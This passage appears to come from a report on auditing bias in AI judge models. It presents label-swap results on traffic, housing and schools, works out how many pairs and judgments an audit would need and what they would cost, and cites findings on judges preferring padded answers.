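| Topic | Verdicts changed by a repeat | Verdicts changed by swapping labels | Net shift towards "resident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 12% | 25% | +15 |
| Housing | 13% | 26% | −14 |
| Schools | 12% | 13% | +1 |

The average net shift is less than one point, although the labels clearly matter on two of the three topics.

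If swapping labels changes about a quarter of verdicts, an audit needs around 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 10 points, and around 780 for 5 points. Testing four groups on five topics, with 200 pairs for each combination, requires 4,000 pairs. That comes to 24,000 judgments if each pair is judged under both labellings, with one labelling repeated as a baseline, and everything is run in both orders. Feng and colleagues report that 19,500 judgments by an inexpensive commercial model cost under $7, so even a judge that costs 20 times as much would be affordable to audit. Writing and checking the pairs would probably cost more than judging them.

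Developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), more accurate judges were less biased, but the bias didn't disappear. A measure of preference for padded answers was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for a model from MiniMax.
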